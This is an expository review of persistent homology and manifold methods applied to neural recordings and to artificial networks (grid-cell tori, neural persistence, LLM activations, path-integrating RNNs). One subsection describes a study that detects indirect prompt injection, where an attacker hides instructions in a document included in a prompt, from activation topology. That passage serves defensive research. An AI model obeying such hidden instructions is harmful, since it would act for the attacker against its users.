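Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, used simulated recordings to estimate how many neurons are enough. They took 1,000 seconds of a real rat's path around a circular enclosure 1.8 metres wide, simulated grid cells with a spacing of 40 centimetres, and calculated the cells' firing rates in 0.2-second bins. They reduced the resulting 5,000 points to 1,000 by repeatedly picking the point furthest from those already picked. They ran each condition 100 times and counted a run as successful if the largest-gap rule found two loops.

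Reliable success required about 20 idealised cells and a recording of at least about 100 seconds. With spiking noise typical of cortex, it required about 80 cells. Kang and colleagues warn that real recordings could need substantially more. Their simulated cells peak at 40 spikes per second, and the noise is independent between cells. The success criterion is also lenient, because it leaves out the void and the largest-gap rule can be right by accident. In one of Damrich and colleagues' tests, the rule gave the expected single loop for nine of ten barcodes that looked like pure noise.

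Gardner and colleagues found a torus in their smallest module, which had 65 cells, and di Sarra and colleagues found that modules with smaller spacing need more cells. Eighty cells is a sensible rough figure for planning, but it isn't a threshold.

Smaller firing fields require more cells because each field covers less of the tile. Using a square enclosure instead of a round one hardly affected recovery of the torus, and neither did using units that each mixed the activity of several grid cells from the module. Random mixtures of this kind roughly preserve distances, so imperfect spike sorting within one module needn't destroy the torus.

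Irregular tuning is a more serious problem, because no number of cells recovered the torus when the firing fields varied too much in position or strength, or when the cells' lattices differed too much. With differing lattices, as with mixed modules, the activity doesn't repeat from tile to tile, so better sampling only makes it clearer that the cloud isn't a torus. The method also failed when the grid spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the rat never visited a complete tile, and only a bigger enclosure can fix that.

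### Mixed populations and product shapes

A recording often includes cells of several types. In the simulations, the torus remained detectable as long as there were fewer than two non-periodic cells per grid cell. The non-periodic cells could be spatial cells with irregular fields or cells whose firing was unrelated to position.

If the other cells encode their own angle, the population's true shape is the product of the two groups' shapes. Grid cells and head-direction cells together give a 3-torus, with one loop for heading and two for position. Kang and colleagues found all three loops only when neither type greatly outnumbered the other. Otherwise the barcode showed only the majority's shape, because the larger group dominates the distances. Conjunctive cells, which respond to both grid position and heading, form a 3-torus by themselves. When they were mixed with grid cells from the same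 module, detecting the 3-torus required at least 120 conjunctive cells and about 240 cells in all, and detection failed when grid cells outnumbered conjunctive cells by more than about 1.5 to 1.

Two grid modules should give a 4-torus, but Kang and colleagues didn't reliably find one in their simulations until they cut the grid spacing to a quarter of its original value. Dividing each angle into ten steps gives 100 combinations on a torus and 10,000 on a 4-torus. The rat moves in only two dimensions, so it has to cross many grid tiles to sample most combinations of the two modules' angles. Failing to find a 4-torus in an ordinary box is therefore poor evidence against two independent modules.

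### Telling the failures apart

A missing loop can have several causes, and they leave different traces in the barcode.

| Problem | Typical symptom | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few units | The number of long loops depends on which cells are included | Add or swap cells |
| Too few time points | Bars start late, and voids disappear before loops | Use a longer stretch of the recording |
| Uneven coverage | One loop starts late | Look for states the animal rarely visited |
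| Outliers | The loop starts on time but ends early | Remove the most isolated points |
| Short-circuits in a neighbour graph | One long loop becomes two shorter ones | Change k, or use effective resistance |
| Noise on many axes | All loops start late and end soon afterwards | Reduce the dimension, or use a spectral distance |

With too few neurons, two different headings can produce nearly the same population vector, which pinches the ring into a figure of eight. If points cover the ring unevenly, the loop doesn't appear until r spans the largest gap. On a ring of radius 1, an empty arc of 60 degrees delays the start of the loop's bar until r = 1. An empty arc of 120 degrees spans a distance of √3, and the loop would fill in at that same value of r, so the barcode has no bar for it.

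Furthest-point thinning makes outliers worse, and Kang and colleagues had to abandon it when they reconstructed the rat's path from noisy spikes.

### Subsampling curves

A subsampling curve shows whether a recording has enough cells. The researcher fixes all analysis settings in advance, draws perhaps 100 random subsets of 20 cells, and records how often the expected holes pass the test. Repeating this with 40, 60 and 80 cells gives the curve. With 100 subsets, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The researcher can also plot a continuous measure, such as the hole score, to avoid relying entirely on a yes-or-no rule.

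A curve that levels off near 100% suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few cells. If the curve is still rising at the full population, more cells would probably help. A flat, low curve points to an explanation other than too few cells, such as irregular tuning, a mixed population or no hole at all. Subsets close to the full size share most of their cells, so the last part of the curve looks steadier than it would across new recordings.

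The same procedure works for recording time, but the subsets should be continuous stretches. Randomly chosen time bins from a whole session cover nearly everything the animal did, so they hide the effect of a short recording. Drawing without repeats is also better. Damrich and colleagues point out that repeated points reduce the effective sample size and bias the barcode.

### A simulated power check

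Subsampling can't show what would happen with more cells than the researcher has. It also can't explain a barcode that shows nothing at any size. For that, the researcher can simulate a population that does have the claimed shape:

1. Fit a tuning curve to each recorded cell, or copy the widths and firing rates of similar cells.
2. Run the animal's actual path through those curves to get an expected count for each cell and bin.
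3. Add spiking noise. Kang and colleagues use F × Poisson(λ/F), which has mean λ and variance Fλ, so F can match the variability of the real cells.
4. Apply the same analysis to at least 100 simulated recordings and count how often it finds the expected holes. That fraction is the power.
5. Do the same for simulations without the hole, to measure the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 30% power. It will find nothing 70% of the time when there is a hole and 95% of the time when there isn't, so finding nothing multiplies the odds of "no hole" by only about 1.4. With 95% power, it multiplies them by 19. Researchers can also estimate how many cells the next experiment needs by increasing the number of simulated cells until the power is acceptable. This estimate will usually be too low, because simulated cells don't drift or share fluctuations unless the researcher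 includes those effects in the simulation.

Grid module S1, whose 72 or 73 cells showed a torus in the open field but not in sleep, would be a good test case. A simulation of the same number of cells, with S1's sleep firing rates and population activity that moves over a torus at a realistic speed, would show how often the analysis misses the torus.

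## Persistent homology of deep-network activations and weights

Neuroscientists usually compute a barcode because a theory predicts a ring or a torus, but researchers who study artificial networks rarely have such a prediction. They mostly use barcodes to compare layers, training stages or kinds of input. The points in their point clouds don't always represent the same thing.

### What the points stand for

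| Source of the barcode | Each point is | Points join early if | A loop would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations over many inputs | One input | They produce similar activations in a layer | The inputs lie around a ring |
| Weights | One unit | A strong weight connects them | A closed chain of strongly connected units |
| Attention | One token of a text | One attends strongly to the other | A closed chain of attention |
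| Activations within one prompt | One token of that prompt | They have similar activations in a layer | The prompt's tokens lie around a ring |

A token is a word or part of a word, and attention weights set how much information one token takes from another. Only the first row matches the point clouds of neuroscience, and even there a loop may not answer the researcher's question. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, point out that a loop describes the shape of one class's activations, not whether the network keeps that class apart from the others. Their visualisation tool therefore tracks only the separate pieces.

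Loops in a graph can also carry less information than they seem to. Attention graphs are the subject of *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022). If a graph has V points, E links and no filled triangles, then

β₁ = E − V + β₀

Suppose the 30 strongest attention links in a 20-token sentence connect all the tokens into one graph. The graph then has 30 − 20 + 1 = 11 loops, regardless of which tokens each link joins. For connected graphs on texts of equal length, the loop count therefore depends only on how many links pass the threshold.

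### Simplification from layer to layer

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked classes of known shape through the layers of trained classifiers. In their simulated datasets, one class consisted of nine disks, nine rings or nine hollow spheres, each entangled with the other class. At every layer they built a neighbour graph, measured distances along it as Isomap does, and counted the holes at one scale.

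The Betti numbers fell as the data passed through the layers. They fell faster with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, than with tanh units, which squeeze all numbers smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. ReLU can close a hole by sending different inputs to the same output, whereas tanh keeps different inputs apart. Shallow networks mainly changed the data's geometry until their final layers, where they changed its topology, while deep networks spread the topological change more evenly across their layers.

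A tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix can't change the topology, so any measured drop in the Betti numbers across such a layer must come from geometry. For example, if 100 points lie about 0.06 apart around a circle of radius 1, multiplying every vertical coordinate by 0.01 leaves the two sides of the ring at most 0.02 apart. The map is invertible, so the ring is still a closed loop, but the barcode no longer has a long loop bar.

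Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, avoids the problem by not measuring distances between outputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies a single affine map within each. It can therefore merge points in only two ways: by flattening a region, or by sending two regions to overlapping places. To find the overlaps, Beshkov takes a data point p in one region and asks whether another region contains any x with

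Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p)

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the network's maps on the two regions. The conditions on x are all linear, so a standard optimisation method (linear programming) can answer exactly. The next step is to glue the matching inputs together and count the holes in the glued shape. Beshkov proves that this gives the correct Betti numbers for the layer if the data manifold meets every region in a convex patch. Under that condition, flattening a region doesn't affect the count.

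In one test, a small network learned to draw an open curve whose ends nearly touched. Persistent homology wrongly detected a loop, but the gluing method did not. Beshkov then reran the experiments with disks, rings and spheres, using 7,500 to 8,000 points for each. Persistent homology again showed the Betti numbers collapsing in the early layers, but with the gluing method they fell much more gradually, suggesting that much of the early simplification was geometric rather than topological.

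The early layers can still matter. Beshkov notes that a final linear classifier needs only a flat boundary between the classes, and that bending or squashing can provide one without closing any holes. The gluing method requires a good estimate of the input's topology. It checks only regions that contain data, so it can miss some mergers, and it can also count a merger with a point outside the data manifold. It takes too much computation to use on large networks.

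Counting holes separately at each layer doesn't show which holes disappear between layers. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) maps each layer's complex to the next, so an analyst can follow individual features through a fully connected network.

*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies a more realistic image classifier, ResNet18. Datta, Hennig and colleagues trained one copy on handwritten digits and another on photographs, then computed barcodes from the second-to-last layer. Bars had longer average lifetimes for images from unfamiliar datasets than for training or test images. The researchers conclude that the network fails to simplify unfamiliar inputs.

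A simpler description, the spacing between neighbouring points, may be enough. In a Rips barcode, the finite bars for connected components have the same lengths as the links of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. Their average length therefore increases when neighbouring points move apart, whatever the shape of the cloud.

### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

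Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, introduced a measure of a network's complexity that needs only its weights. They take absolute values and divide by the largest weight in the network. Within each layer, they then add links between input and output units from the strongest down, and record the weight w of every link that joins two separate pieces. With an exponent of 2, the layer's neural persistence is

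NP = √(1 + Σ(1 − w)²)

Suppose the first of two input units connects to two output units with weights 1 and 0.5, and the second connects to the same two with weights 0.2 and 0.4. The links with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 join all four units, and the link with weight 0.2 only closes a loop. The result is √(1 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.36) = 1.27. Dividing by the largest possible value, √3 here, makes layers of different sizes comparable, and the network's score is the average over its layers. The measure ignores loops. Its main attraction was that researchers could stop training when the score stopped growing, without setting aside validation data.

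Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested what neural persistence captures by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the same weights but removes any tendency for large ones to share a row or column. In linear classifiers, which have a single layer, shuffling changed the score considerably. Among classifiers trained on the same dataset, however, the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the differences in score.

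In deeper networks, shuffling made no detectable difference in any layer except the first, so the score was roughly a substitute for the variance, which is far easier to compute. Variance also worked about as well as the score for deciding when to stop training. Using variance led to two more passes through the data on average and slightly higher test accuracy.

Girrbach and colleagues proposed a replacement that covers the whole network. It standardises the weights in each layer, then links every network input to every output through the path whose weakest weight is strongest. This score no longer followed the variance of the weights, but it was no better for deciding when to stop training. A version that multiplies the weights by the activations for a particular image did help to detect corrupted images. They conclude that it remains difficult to judge from a network's weights alone how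 well it generalises.

The original score also doesn't suit many current architectures. Datta and colleagues point out that graphs of adjacent layers can't represent skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers.

### Language models under attack

Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each point was the activation of a prompt's last token in one layer. Some prompts were clean, and others were poisoned by indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the prompt includes. For each layer, they drew 64 random clouds of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of poisoned ones. They summarised every barcode in 41 numbers, such as the average lifetime of its loops. After they removed the redundant numbers, a logistic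 regression distinguished clean from poisoned clouds perfectly in every model.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the regression classifies clouds of 4,096 prompts rather than single prompts. If an injection shifts some quantity by a tenth of its standard deviation, the average over 4,096 prompts moves by 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard errors. The training and test clouds also share many prompts, because the dataset has just over 62,000 prompts and 64 clouds of 4,096 use each one about four times on average.

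Ordinary linear classifiers did nearly as well on the harder task of classifying single prompts from their raw activations. In Mistral 7B, they were at least 99.5% accurate in every tested layer from the eighth onwards, and the best of them also reached 99.5% in the first layer. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the activations, and say that barcodes are more useful for describing how the two groups differ.

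The paper reports that poisoned prompts give more spread-out clouds with fewer loops, which form later and last longer, and calls this "topological compression". In layer 24 of LLaMA-3 8B, for example, loops in the poisoned clouds formed 0.99 later on average but lasted only 0.03 longer. The most informative number was the average death of the pieces, which is again the average link length in a minimum spanning tree. Enlarging a cloud without changing its shape would also raise that average and lengthen every loop bar.

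The number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape because enlarging the point cloud wouldn't affect it, but the difference in number was less consistent. Its direction varied between layers in LLaMA-3 70B and reversed in layer 32 of the smallest model. Fay and colleagues don't try to interpret individual loops, so here the barcodes supplied features for a classifier but did not identify a shape.

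A second analysis computes a separate barcode for each prompt. It plots each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations in two consecutive layers. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had more loop structure in early layers and less in later ones, while poisoned prompts followed the opposite trend. Shuffling which neuron was which removed the difference, so it depends on how particular neurons change between layers. However, a loop in this plot is a gap in a scatter of neurons, not evidence of a ring in the model's activation space.

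### Changes during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) used the same 41 numbers to follow four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters during fine-tuning on examples that taught them to be helpful, harmless or both. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran the same 750 prompts, in three groups of 250, and recorded the last token's activation in five layers. They measured the speed of change as the distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints.

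Change peaked early in training, near step 20 of 300 in Gemma-3-1B, for example. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, significantly more of the change fell in the first third of training than when the checkpoints were shuffled. Repeating the training with different random seeds in three of the models gave nearly the same curves.

The early burst also appeared in simpler measures. The movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between its points all rose at the same stage, but they soon returned to their baselines, by about step 35 in Gemma, while the barcode distance stayed higher. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology detects reorganisation that the simpler measures miss. They may be right, but small movements of the points also change hundreds of short bars, so the excess could be a higher noise floor.

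Their Gaussian control makes this concern more serious. A shapeless Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 loops, and its pieces had a persistence entropy of 5.07. Persistence entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each bar's share of the total length, and it is highest when all the bars are equally long. The barcodes came from samples of 160 points, which have 159 finite bars for pieces, so the maximum entropy is log 159, or 5.07. The Gaussian cloud was at this maximum, as expected when distances between points become nearly equal in high dimensions. The fine-tuned models had values close to this, so the entropy alone reveals little about their structure.

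The evidence that different training goals leave different traces is also weak. The differences at the end of training were large, but they came from one run per goal, which is too few for the permutation test to give a p-value. Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early part of training with three seeds per goal in three models, and the goals were indistinguishable at that stage, with p-values between 0.92 and 0.998. They also warn that treating overlapping subsamples of a point cloud as independent greatly exaggerates significance, a criticism that applies to the perfect scores in the prompt-injection study.

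The barcodes peaked before the model's output did in five of nine runs and at the same time in the other four. The lead was never more than one checkpoint, or five training steps, so the study can't establish much about which changes first.

### The tokens of one question

A barcode from a single prompt could be more useful in practice because it might flag a problem before the model answers. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried this with questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They treated the activations of a question's tokens in one layer as a point cloud and reduced its barcode to seven numbers, three for pieces and four for loops. A logistic regression then classified the question from these numbers.

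Across eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, detection of ambiguous questions averaged a macro-F1 of 78.6%, a score that gives both classes equal weight. A classifier given the activations of seven selected neurons averaged 75.5% and did better in three of the eight models. On a harder task with nine categories, the averages were 39.4% and 36.6%, respectively.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their seven numbers separate clear questions from ambiguous ones if the tokens of ambiguous questions form well-separated groups or a prominent loop. The classification results don't show that real questions meet this condition. The first of the seven numbers is again the average spanning-tree link, and longer questions may give denser clouds, which would shorten it.

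The barcode method's scores were also suspiciously uniform, ranging from 78.0% to 79.3% across all eight models, while those for the seven neurons ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. The barcode could therefore mostly reflect something in the text itself, such as its length or repeated words. A classifier based on question length or the mean distance between tokens would be a simple test of this, but the main comparison includes neither.

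Jiang and colleagues also used the same seven numbers to steer two of the models. For each question, the program found training questions with similar barcodes, including some the model had handled well and some it had answered without acknowledging the problem. It then added the difference between the two groups' average activations to the model's own activations. Among test questions that the unsteered models had handled badly, 51% of the steered answers acknowledged the problem, compared with 27% for steering based on the seven neurons. The neuron method used one direction for all questions, so the improvement might come from tailoring the direction to each question. Jiang and colleagues would need to compare barcode matching with matching by ordinary activation similarity to show that the barcode is responsible.

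### 141 hypotheses about gene models

The most extensive use of null models comes from biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, examined scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the networks represent genes, and recorded both failures and successes. About 27 passed the first null model chosen for them, but fewer than 15 met the strictest standard, which required a result to beat every type of null model.

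A 5% error rate would produce about seven false positives in 141 tests, so chance alone would not explain 27 positive results. But at least 15 other hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under stricter controls. In all 24 tests, one group of measurements improved the prediction of which genes regulate each other, but the improvement did not exceed what the null models could produce in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split.

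The results for loops were similar. Each point was a gene, represented by its activations averaged over many cells. The test compared the total lifetime of all loops with the total after shuffling each feature's values among the genes. In scGPT, the total was significantly higher than in the shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for immune tissue and a second lung dataset. As with the circular-shift shuffle, a correlated cloud without a hole might also have a higher total than its shuffled version.

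Kendiukhov then used a null model that rewires the neighbour graph but preserves each gene's number of neighbours. None of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov infers that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours and are not a robust global feature. But the result is hard to interpret because randomly rewired graphs tend to have many unfilled loops, so a real ring might not raise the total lifetime above theirs. The total lifetime also can't identify a ring, since many short bars can add up to the same value as one long bar.

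The result that held up best in the study concerned clusters of genes in scGPT's activations rather than holes. These clusters matched records of which genes a regulator switches on and which it switches off.

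## Manifold methods on recurrent and vision networks

For most deep networks, nobody knows in advance what shape the activations should form. Networks trained to track an agent's position are an exception, because the activity of grid cells in rats forms a torus and researchers can look for one in these networks too.

### Training a network to track position

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units on simulated walks around a box 2.2 metres wide. At each step the network received the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of 512 simulated place cells. This task is called path integration because the network must add up velocities to track the animal's position.

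When the target place cells were broad bumps, the units' firing maps formed square lattices. When each place cell also had an inhibitory surround, so that its target output dipped just outside its field, the maps became irregular. Adding a constraint that no unit's activity could be negative then produced hexagonal lattices.

Their theory explains why. The maps that best reproduce the place cells are waves across the floor, and the inhibitory surround makes one wavelength best in every direction, so many combinations of waves do equally well. The rule against negative activity breaks the tie. It adds a term to the training objective that averages the product of three waves over the floor, and this average is zero unless

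k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

where each k gives a wave's direction and frequency. Three vectors of equal length add up to zero only if they are 120 degrees apart, and three such waves make a hexagonal lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues then searched for population vectors that the network would hold steady. These lay along a torus in a six-dimensional projection. Their barcode had the Betti numbers of a torus, and its four main bars were much longer than any in shuffled data. But in the full space of 4,096 units, the surface only approximately closed up. It closed better when they used only the most grid-like units, so the torus describes only part of the network's activity.

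### Did the training target build in the grid?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had already challenged earlier versions of this result in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, targets and settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid-like map. They had concentrated the search on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the low count.

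Networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps did not develop grids. Grids required a target with an inhibitory surround, and only a narrow range of surround shapes produced them. In one search of 1,086 runs within the range where grids were theoretically possible, a single run beat the grid scores from the standard target, and two repeats with different random seeds did not. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the place cells several fields of varied sizes, as real ones have, the networks still tracked position accurately but had no grid cells. The width of the target fields also set the grid spacing, so the model did not predict the spacing independently.

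This criticism is convincing about hexagons. A Gaussian bump has its strongest Fourier component at zero frequency, which has no spatial pattern. Subtracting a wider bump can move the peak to a particular wavelength, and the network then copies that wavelength from its target.

Path integration may still matter for the torus. In their review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that models with the same kind of target but no path integration produce two groups of hexagonal maps, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Adding path integration gives the two groups the same orientation. Without this shared orientation, the cells can't form the single torus of a grid module.

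Dorrell and Whittington take the unrealistic place cells more seriously than the need for finely tuned settings, which they consider a minor problem because the brain could use those settings. An eLife reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* raises a more basic objection. A trained network can test whether grid cells serve a given function or, if we already know the function, show which biological constraints produce grid cells. The reviewer notes that critics have faulted this line of work for trying to do both at once.

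### A torus that doesn't come from grid cells

The torus and the hexagonal maps can also come from different units. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, found a group of units in a trained network that kept the same torus across several environments. Most of these units had band-like maps rather than hexagonal ones. Removing these units destroyed the network's path integration, while removing the grid cells did not.

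Dorrell and Whittington take a simple geometric explanation from a 2025 analysis by Chu and colleagues. The network splits movement in two dimensions into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with a ring attractor. Together, the two rings form a torus. Recordings from rats instead support a circuit in which grid cells that also respond to direction shift the activity. A torus barcode is therefore compatible with both mechanisms, and only the ablation experiment showed which units the network needed. Another network, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, tracks position without any grid cells.

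Barcodes can also mislead when researchers use them to rank networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, gave each unit a leak, so that its next activity is a mixture of its old activity and its new input:

r(t+1) = (1 − α) r(t) + α φ(W r(t) + input)

Here φ is the unit's response function and W holds the recurrent weights. Grids were most regular when α was between about 0.90 and 0.95, where a unit keeps only 5–10% of its previous activity. To compare topology, Zhang and colleagues treated each place in the box as a point, reduced these points to seven principal components, and used cosine distances. The leaky network had longer bars for loops and voids.

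But they summarised each dimension by the average lifetime of its three longest finite bars. A torus has two loops and one void, so these averages include one extra loop and two extra voids. Loop lifetimes of 10, 9 and 2 have the same average as 7, 7 and 7, but only the first set looks like a torus. Their targets also had the inhibitory surround that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised.

*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) relies on pictures. Spectral embedding, a neighbour-graph method, shows a torus, and projections along the axes of the grid show three rings. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) instead builds a torus into the model, adds the requirement that distances be preserved, and gets hexagonal maps. This is useful for studying what follows from a torus, but it can't show that training would produce one.

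### Modular addition

Path integration combines a series of movements, just as adding numbers on a clock face combines steps around a circle. Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026) analyze tasks of this kind in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, using group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and undone. In their networks, hidden units abruptly split into modules during training. Each module handles one basic component of the group, and the phases of its units spread roughly evenly.

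In addition modulo p, numbers wrap around after p, so 9 + 5 = 2 when p = 12. A network can represent the number a as an angle θₐ = 2πka/p, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Suppose each hidden unit has its own phase φ and adds a wave for each of the two inputs, a and b. Its total input is

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = 2 cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2 + φ)

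Across many units with different phases, the first factor gives the distance from the centre of a plane and the second gives the direction, so the full set of input pairs fills a disc, which has no holes. If each unit instead has unrelated phases for a and b, the population keeps both angles and the cloud is a torus. A later layer that keeps only the sum gives a ring. The disc, torus and ring have different Betti numbers, and sampling is not an obstacle because a researcher can run every possible input, which for p = 113 is only 12,769 pairs.

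Topology has helped settle whether transformers with different forms of attention learn different algorithms for this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that they do. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) grouped the units that share a frequency and studied each group as one population. Across hundreds of trained networks, it found that the two designs produce equivalent shapes, and concluded that they use the same algorithm. That conclusion also depends on how the units combine their inputs, because the same shape can come from different mechanisms, as the path-integrating networks show.

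### Comparing flows in decision networks

Two networks may also occupy the same region of activity space and move through it differently. Gosztolai and colleagues tested MARBLE, which compares local patterns of flow, on recurrent networks trained to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. The connection matrix of each network had rank two, meaning it can be written as

W = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ

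The recurrent connections can therefore push the activity only along the directions m₁ and m₂. A stronger stimulus doesn't change the plane these directions span, but it changes how states move, including where the network switches from one decision to the other. MARBLE detected these changes and related them to stimulus strength and decision thresholds, but aligning the networks' linear subspaces did not detect them. A method that compares only planes is unlikely to detect changes that leave the plane the same, so the result is mainly a reason not to use such a method to study dynamics.

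Linear comparisons can also overstate how closely a network resembles a brain. An earlier study reported that path-integrating networks predicted activity in mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues retrained its five architectures and found that those with a higher participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality, had better prediction scores. More dimensions can help a linear regression fit neural activity whether or not the network resembles the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

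### Stimuli as points and neurons as points

In vision research, a point cloud usually has one point per stimulus. Bertram, Dyballa and their colleagues call this a decoding manifold, because stimuli that are far apart in it are easy to tell apart using the neurons' activity. An encoding manifold has one point per neuron, whose coordinates describe how that neuron responds to all the stimuli, so neurons with similar responses lie close together. Benas and colleagues similarly treated neurons as points to look for wiring in model grid cells.

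In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) build the encoding manifold by arranging the responses in a three-way table of neurons, stimuli and times, and factorising it into a few non-negative components. They use each neuron's weights on these components as its coordinates, join neighbouring neurons in a graph, and apply diffusion maps. This method gives separate clusters that match known cell types in the mouse retina, but a continuous spread in V1. The match in the retina is an important check, because neighbour-graph methods can create clusters that are not in the data.

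They applied both views to a foundation model of mouse visual cortex, a large network that other researchers had trained to predict neurons' responses to video. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis with further comparisons to recordings.

| Part of the model | Stimuli as points | Units as points |
|---|---|---|
| Early encoder | Stimuli mixed together | Includes an arm of units that respond to everything |
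| Recurrent module | Clearest clusters | Regions with distinct selectivity, and no unselective arm |
| Readout | Weaker clusters | Separate clusters, nearly one for each feature map |
| Output | Weaker clusters | Continuous, as in V1, but with many brief responses that V1 lacks |

The model's output therefore resembles V1 in its overall arrangement, but the model produces this arrangement by mixing many specialised features in its last step. Standard similarity scores did not reveal the mismatch between the recurrent module's units and V1 neurons. Averaged over four measures, similarity to V1 peaked in that module, at 0.53.

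The unselective arm shows how useful it can be to look at units as points. The retina has nothing like it. Bertram and colleagues traced it to padding, the extra values that a convolutional network adds around the edges of an image. The arm disappeared when they sampled units only from the centre of each feature map.

The first encoder layer also contained loops, one for each moving striped pattern. These probably come from the stimulus. The stripes repeat as they drift, and a convolutional layer's response shifts with them, so the activity returns to its starting point. One similarity measure that compares dynamics gave this layer a misleadingly high score, probably because of these loops.

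Bertram and colleagues studied one model with a limited set of stimuli, and each decoding manifold had only 48 points. They mostly use "topology" to mean whether a manifold is clustered or continuous, and they didn't count loops or voids.

### The same decoding with different units

A decoding measure can miss how a network's units are organised for a simple mathematical reason. Let X be a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let Q be a rotation. Then

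(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ

so rotating the activity leaves every distance between stimuli unchanged. Suppose one unit responds only to the digit 3 and another only to the digit 7, giving population vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They are still 1.41 apart, but now both units respond to both digits.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed that something similar can happen in trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some of them, they added a loss that pulled together units with the same preferred digit, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They compared both versions with the ordinary networks, using 20 random seeds for each.

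| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary | Clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, which compares distances between stimuli | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA, which compares similarities between stimuli | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, which rotates one cloud to fit the other | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last row uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is based on the matching of two clouds that best preserves the distances within each. The drop in this score is unsurprising because the added loss rearranged the units directly. More importantly, the other three scores barely changed. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were slightly more accurate (31.8%) than the clustered ones (28.2%).

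Bertram and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they chose subsets of real neurons, either spread across the encoding manifold or concentrated in a few places. In one recording, however, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the concentrated subset, so at least one decoding measure is sensitive to the difference.

They also tried a vision transformer, treating each combination of image patch and hidden dimension as a neuron, and again the similarity scores barely changed. Encoding manifolds are harder to interpret here. A rotation that leaves all the decoding measures unchanged can completely rearrange the encoding manifold, so the method depends on individual units being meaningful. That assumption is reasonable for neurons and for units that each apply their own nonlinearity, but it is less clear that it holds for the hidden dimensions of a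 transformer.

### Tools still waiting for a trial

CEBRA, pi-VAE and MIND have little or no published use on the activations of trained artificial networks. This is partly because pi-VAE's standard noise model is for spike counts, while activations can be negative and usually have no noise. MIND needs a sequence of states over time, which rules out networks that process each input separately. CEBRA could run on almost any network, but PCA or a barcode may already be enough when every unit is available and there is no noise to remove.

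A fair test would start with a network whose latent variables we know, such as one trained on modular addition, where the two input angles form a torus. The researcher could give CEBRA or pi-VAE the label for one angle and check whether the method preserves the other. CEBRA would need at least four output dimensions to embed the torus. For MIND, a path-integrating network would be a better choice.

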